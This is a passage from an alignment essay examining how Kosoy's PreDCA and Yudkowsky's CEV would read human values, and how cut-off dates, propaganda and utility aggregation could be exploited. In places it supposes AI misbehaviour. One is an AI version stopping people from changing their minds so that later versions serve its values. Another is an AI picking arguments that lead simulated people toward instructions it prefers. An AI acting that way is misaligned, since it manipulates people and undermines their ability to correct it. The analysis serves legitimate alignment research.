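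The campaign needed only 11 converts, not 18, to give Y a majority of 51 to 49, because each convert takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other. Supporters of Y would have to kill 21 opponents to get a majority, so propaganda is both easier and less risky.

Setting the cut-off at the announcement avoids this, provided the designers choose that date before seeing these numbers. Otherwise, they can pick whichever date makes their preferred option win.

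### People who know the date

Staff and investors also usually know about a project before it is announced, and outsiders may guess. A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* suggested extrapolating everyone in secret and telling the public afterwards, but admitted they would be suspicious of any organisation that did so. That suspicion would be justified, because the public couldn't check whether the organisation had picked a date that suited it.

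People who know the cut-off date can also change their own preferences. When Ann really came to hate moderate speed, she risked a miserable ride. With a cut-off, she only has to hate it when the AI reads her mind. She can stop hating it afterwards, and the car will still treat moderate speed as unbearable to her. If the AI kept reading her preferences, she would have to keep hating moderate speed to keep her influence.

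If PreDCA works as Kosoy intends, Ann shouldn't be able to fool it by pretending to hate moderate speed, because the AI looks at the program behind her behaviour. An AI that had to rely on records would be easier to fool. With a cut-off twenty years ago, it would have to reconstruct what people wanted from old letters, surveys and purchases, and whoever controls those archives could alter them.

### Earlier AI systems

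Kosoy's AI gives no weight to the goals of earlier AI systems, but it does count the preferences of people who have been talking to those systems for years. The shift towards personal values that Rahman and colleagues measured faded quickly, but if daily use over many years had a lasting effect in the same direction, PreDCA would treat the resulting values as what people want. The new AI would not have contributed to that effect, though the company that built it might also have built the chatbots.

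Setting the cut-off at switch-on also becomes less meaningful if developers replace their AI every year and each version reads people's values on the day it starts. The 2026 version can't gain by changing people's values after it starts, but the 2027 version will serve whatever those values have become. In the long run, each version would serve values that earlier versions had influenced.

The 2026 version might also try to prevent this. It serves people's values as they were in 2026, and by that standard its successor should serve those same values. It would therefore have a reason to stop people from changing their minds before the next version reads their values, even when they have good reasons to change.

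Current training methods don't offer such a clear starting point, because RLHF raters often judge answers that the model itself wrote. A developer could collect all the judgments beforehand, using answers written by people, but those writers and the raters might have used earlier models.

### Values that can't grow

On Arbital, Yudkowsky considers what would have happened if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligent AI and given it their values directly. He says they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. An AI that read people's values as they were in ancient Greece might still be arranging such deaths long after the Greeks' descendants had stopped wanting them.

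One reply is that people's preferences can include a wish for later generations to decide for themselves. The AI would then leave room for moral growth, but only if most people had that wish at the cut-off. Kosoy lists a related weakness of PreDCA. Once the AI is confident that it has identified its precursors correctly, it will defer to its users only as far as their earlier utility functions require. If Ann objects to the AI's actions in 2050, her objection matters only if her younger self wanted the AI to listen to it, or if the AI learns something new from it about what her younger self wanted.

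Letting the AI follow people's values as they change isn't safe either. Yudkowsky points out that not every change is an improvement. If an AI did nothing for a thousand years and then asked people what they wanted, they might have accidentally blissed themselves out while modifying their own brains. *Two questions about CEV that worry me* asks what evidence we have that even the past changes that led to our present values were progress. By our own standards they were, but people with other values could say the same about the history that produced theirs.

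Yudkowsky's solution allows only certain kinds of change, such as those that come from learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding oneself better. The Greeks could have noticed that people sometimes change their minds for such reasons, and asked the AI to work out where this would lead them. PreDCA could include a step like this, but then the AI would no longer serve people simply as they were.

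### Behaviour that fits several utility functions

Reading people's preferences is still a problem whichever date we choose. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* mentions an argument by Armstrong and Mindermann that we can't infer a utility function from behaviour alone, because any behaviour perfectly serves a wish to behave that way. Kosoy disagrees, and the penalty for length deals with that kind of explanation, as it did for Bob and his window.

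The penalty helps less when two explanations are about equally simple. Bob might shut the window because he hates the noise of cars or because he hates the smell of their exhaust. Both explanations fit all twenty evenings. If describing one takes 8 bits and the other 9, the AI considers the first only twice as probable. That might be good enough until the AI has to judge whether Bob would mind a car that is silent but still smells, since the answer depends on which explanation is right.

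Kosoy answers that the AI studies Bob's program as well as his actual behavior, so it can work out how he would have reacted to a silent car. This is much better evidence, if the AI can reconstruct his mind in enough detail. But sometimes Bob's reaction would depend on how someone described the car to him, and then even a perfect copy of his mind wouldn't give a single answer. Kosoy suspects that imperfect agents such as humans have somewhat ambiguous utility functions, and thinks the AI could probably resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or by being cautious. An arbitrary choice is hard to accept when one interpretation of his values leads to a fast car and another to a slow one.

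Yudkowsky thinks the whole task is far harder than it sounds. In an exchange with Kosoy, he wrote that if humans had a utility function and we knew what it was, we wouldn't need CEV. He argued that we can only gather data about people's preferences while AI systems are still weak enough to be safe, when people face fairly ordinary choices. A superintelligent AI would have to apply those data to options nobody has ever faced, and it couldn't check its conclusions by asking people, because it could fool them or take them apart. He considered this much harder than training an AI to accept correction.

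Kosoy agreed that the problem is tricky but thought it could probably be solved. She replied that taking people apart doesn't change the programs that were running before the AI started, and that a program provides more information than a list of actions. This is a good answer to the worry about fooling or killing people. It is less convincing about new options, because Bob's mind in 2026 may not contain a definite view on whether he wants to live for ten thousand years or merge with his neighbour. There is also no working system that could show whether her definitions match what we mean by a person's wishes.

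### Serving one user or many

Kosoy's AI would take as its user the precursor that it can affect, and that can affect it, in the shortest time. Ann sees every word the AI puts on her screen and can answer within seconds, while Bob notices the AI only when the car drives past, so the AI would choose Ann. In the example with 100 people, the AI would serve whoever was at the keyboard, whether the division was 60 to 40 or 42 to 58.

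This rule keeps the AI from serving distant aliens, but it gives people a strong reason to fight for control of the keyboard. It could also choose someone nobody meant to put in charge, such as a night-shift technician. One reader of *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* thought it would hardly matter if an AI followed only its builder, since a builder tempted to serve all of humanity must already care about what others want. *Two questions about CEV that worry me* similarly asks why Yudkowsky couldn't have the AI look at him alone and infer his best idea for fulfilling humanity's wishes. That may be fine for people who trust Yudkowsky, but others would have no protection if he or the technician cared less about them than they hoped.

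If the AI serves all 100 people, it has to put their utilities on one scale, which the fourth step doesn't provide. Doubling all of Bob's utilities leaves *p* the same, because the same ways of behaving still do at least as well as his, and the doubling adds very little to the length of the description. If, on some scale, the 42 people who favour X at switch-on gain 3 units each from it and the 58 others gain 2 units each from Y, X wins by 126 to 116. If everyone's utilities were normalised to the same range, Y would win. Kosoy leaves the choice of method open.

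Even an AI with a single user needs a common scale for utilities if it isn't sure who that user is. A commenter on *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* gave the example of a sealed envelope that is equally likely to contain either of two utility functions. An AI can't maximise the expected value of the function in the envelope without some way of comparing the two. Suppose Kosoy's AI thinks there is a 60% chance that its user is Ann, who gains 10 units from fast driving, and a 40% chance that it is Bob, who gains 6 from slow driving. Fast driving has the higher expected utility, at 6 compared with 2.4. If we multiply Bob's utilities by 3, slow driving has the higher expected utility, at 7.2 compared with 6. Kosoy proposes either normalising the utility functions from different hypotheses or letting the hypotheses vote, with more probable ones getting more votes.

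### Would knowing more undo the propaganda?

CEV is based on what people would want if they knew more, so it might count some of the 18 converts as favouring X again. Suppose the campaign falsely told 10 of them that X causes cancer, and taught the other 8 to care more about national glory than about their neighbours. If the 10 knew the truth, they would favour X again, and X would win by 52 to 48. If only 8 of the 18 had been converted by a lie, the result would be a tie, and if fewer had, Y would win.

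PreDCA might bring back the same 10 people without any extrapolation. The lie changed their beliefs about X but not how much they wanted to avoid cancer. A misled person's program also includes how they would respond to the truth.

Extrapolation could go further by showing people their own motives. Yudkowsky imagines a man who believes he wants to ban green shoes out of the goodness of his heart. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and he might change his mind. Propaganda often exploits such resentment. The 8 converts to national glory would also learn that someone had deliberately manipulated them, and many people distrust a conviction once they know somebody planted it.

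But no fact contradicts a wish for national glory. The converts might accept that they got this wish from propaganda and point out that the other 92 people got their values from parents, schools and luck. All values have causes, so the AI can't discount one just for having a cause. CEV also makes people more like the people they wish to be, and a convert may wish to be more devoted. Extrapolating his values would then strengthen the effect of the propaganda.

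If everyone reached the same conclusions after enough thought, wherever they started, extrapolation would undo any brainwashing. The cut-off date wouldn't matter either, because people from 1900 and 2000 would end up agreeing. That is a lot to assume about people as different as an ancient Greek soldier and a modern pacifist. Without this assumption, propaganda before the cut-off can change the conclusions people would eventually reach, and the AI may adopt those conclusions.

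The result can also depend on the order in which people hear the arguments. Suppose a man's support for X starts at 50 out of 100, and each argument moves him halfway towards its conclusion. If he hears the case for X and then the case against, his support rises to 75 and falls to 37.5, so he ends up opposing X. In the opposite order, it falls to 25 and rises to 62.5, so he ends up supporting it. Real people are less mechanical, but Yudkowsky allows for something similar when he discusses a person whose pizza preferences are circular, and who might ask for different things depending on how we explain the problem to them. In that case, Yudkowsky would fall back on something simpler, such as letting them choose their own toppings.

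The AI could try many different orders and ignore opinions that vary with them, much as CEV discounts wishes that are hard to predict. If this removed all 18 converts from the count, X would win by only 42 to 40, which is not the broad agreement that CEV is meant to find. Supporters of Y could then try to confuse people instead of converting them. Making 21 of X's original 60 supporters undecided would leave X with 39 votes against 40, the same result as if those 21 had died. The rule would also give the most weight to people whom no argument can move, so propaganda would work best by closing people's minds.

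The extrapolation itself might also persuade people of things that aren't true. Nobody can hear every argument, so the AI has to decide which ones its simulated people hear, in what words and for how long. The most persuasive arguments may win even if they aren't the soundest. Yudkowsky warns that the simulated future could contain material that hacks the mind of a programmer who looks at it. Such material could also affect the simulated people, and the AI takes its instructions from them. An AI that preferred some instructions to others could choose arguments that lead to the ones it prefers, like Armstrong's AI that asks its programmers leading questions. The designers could prevent this by fixing the arguments and their order in advance, but supporters of X and Y would then both want to choose them.
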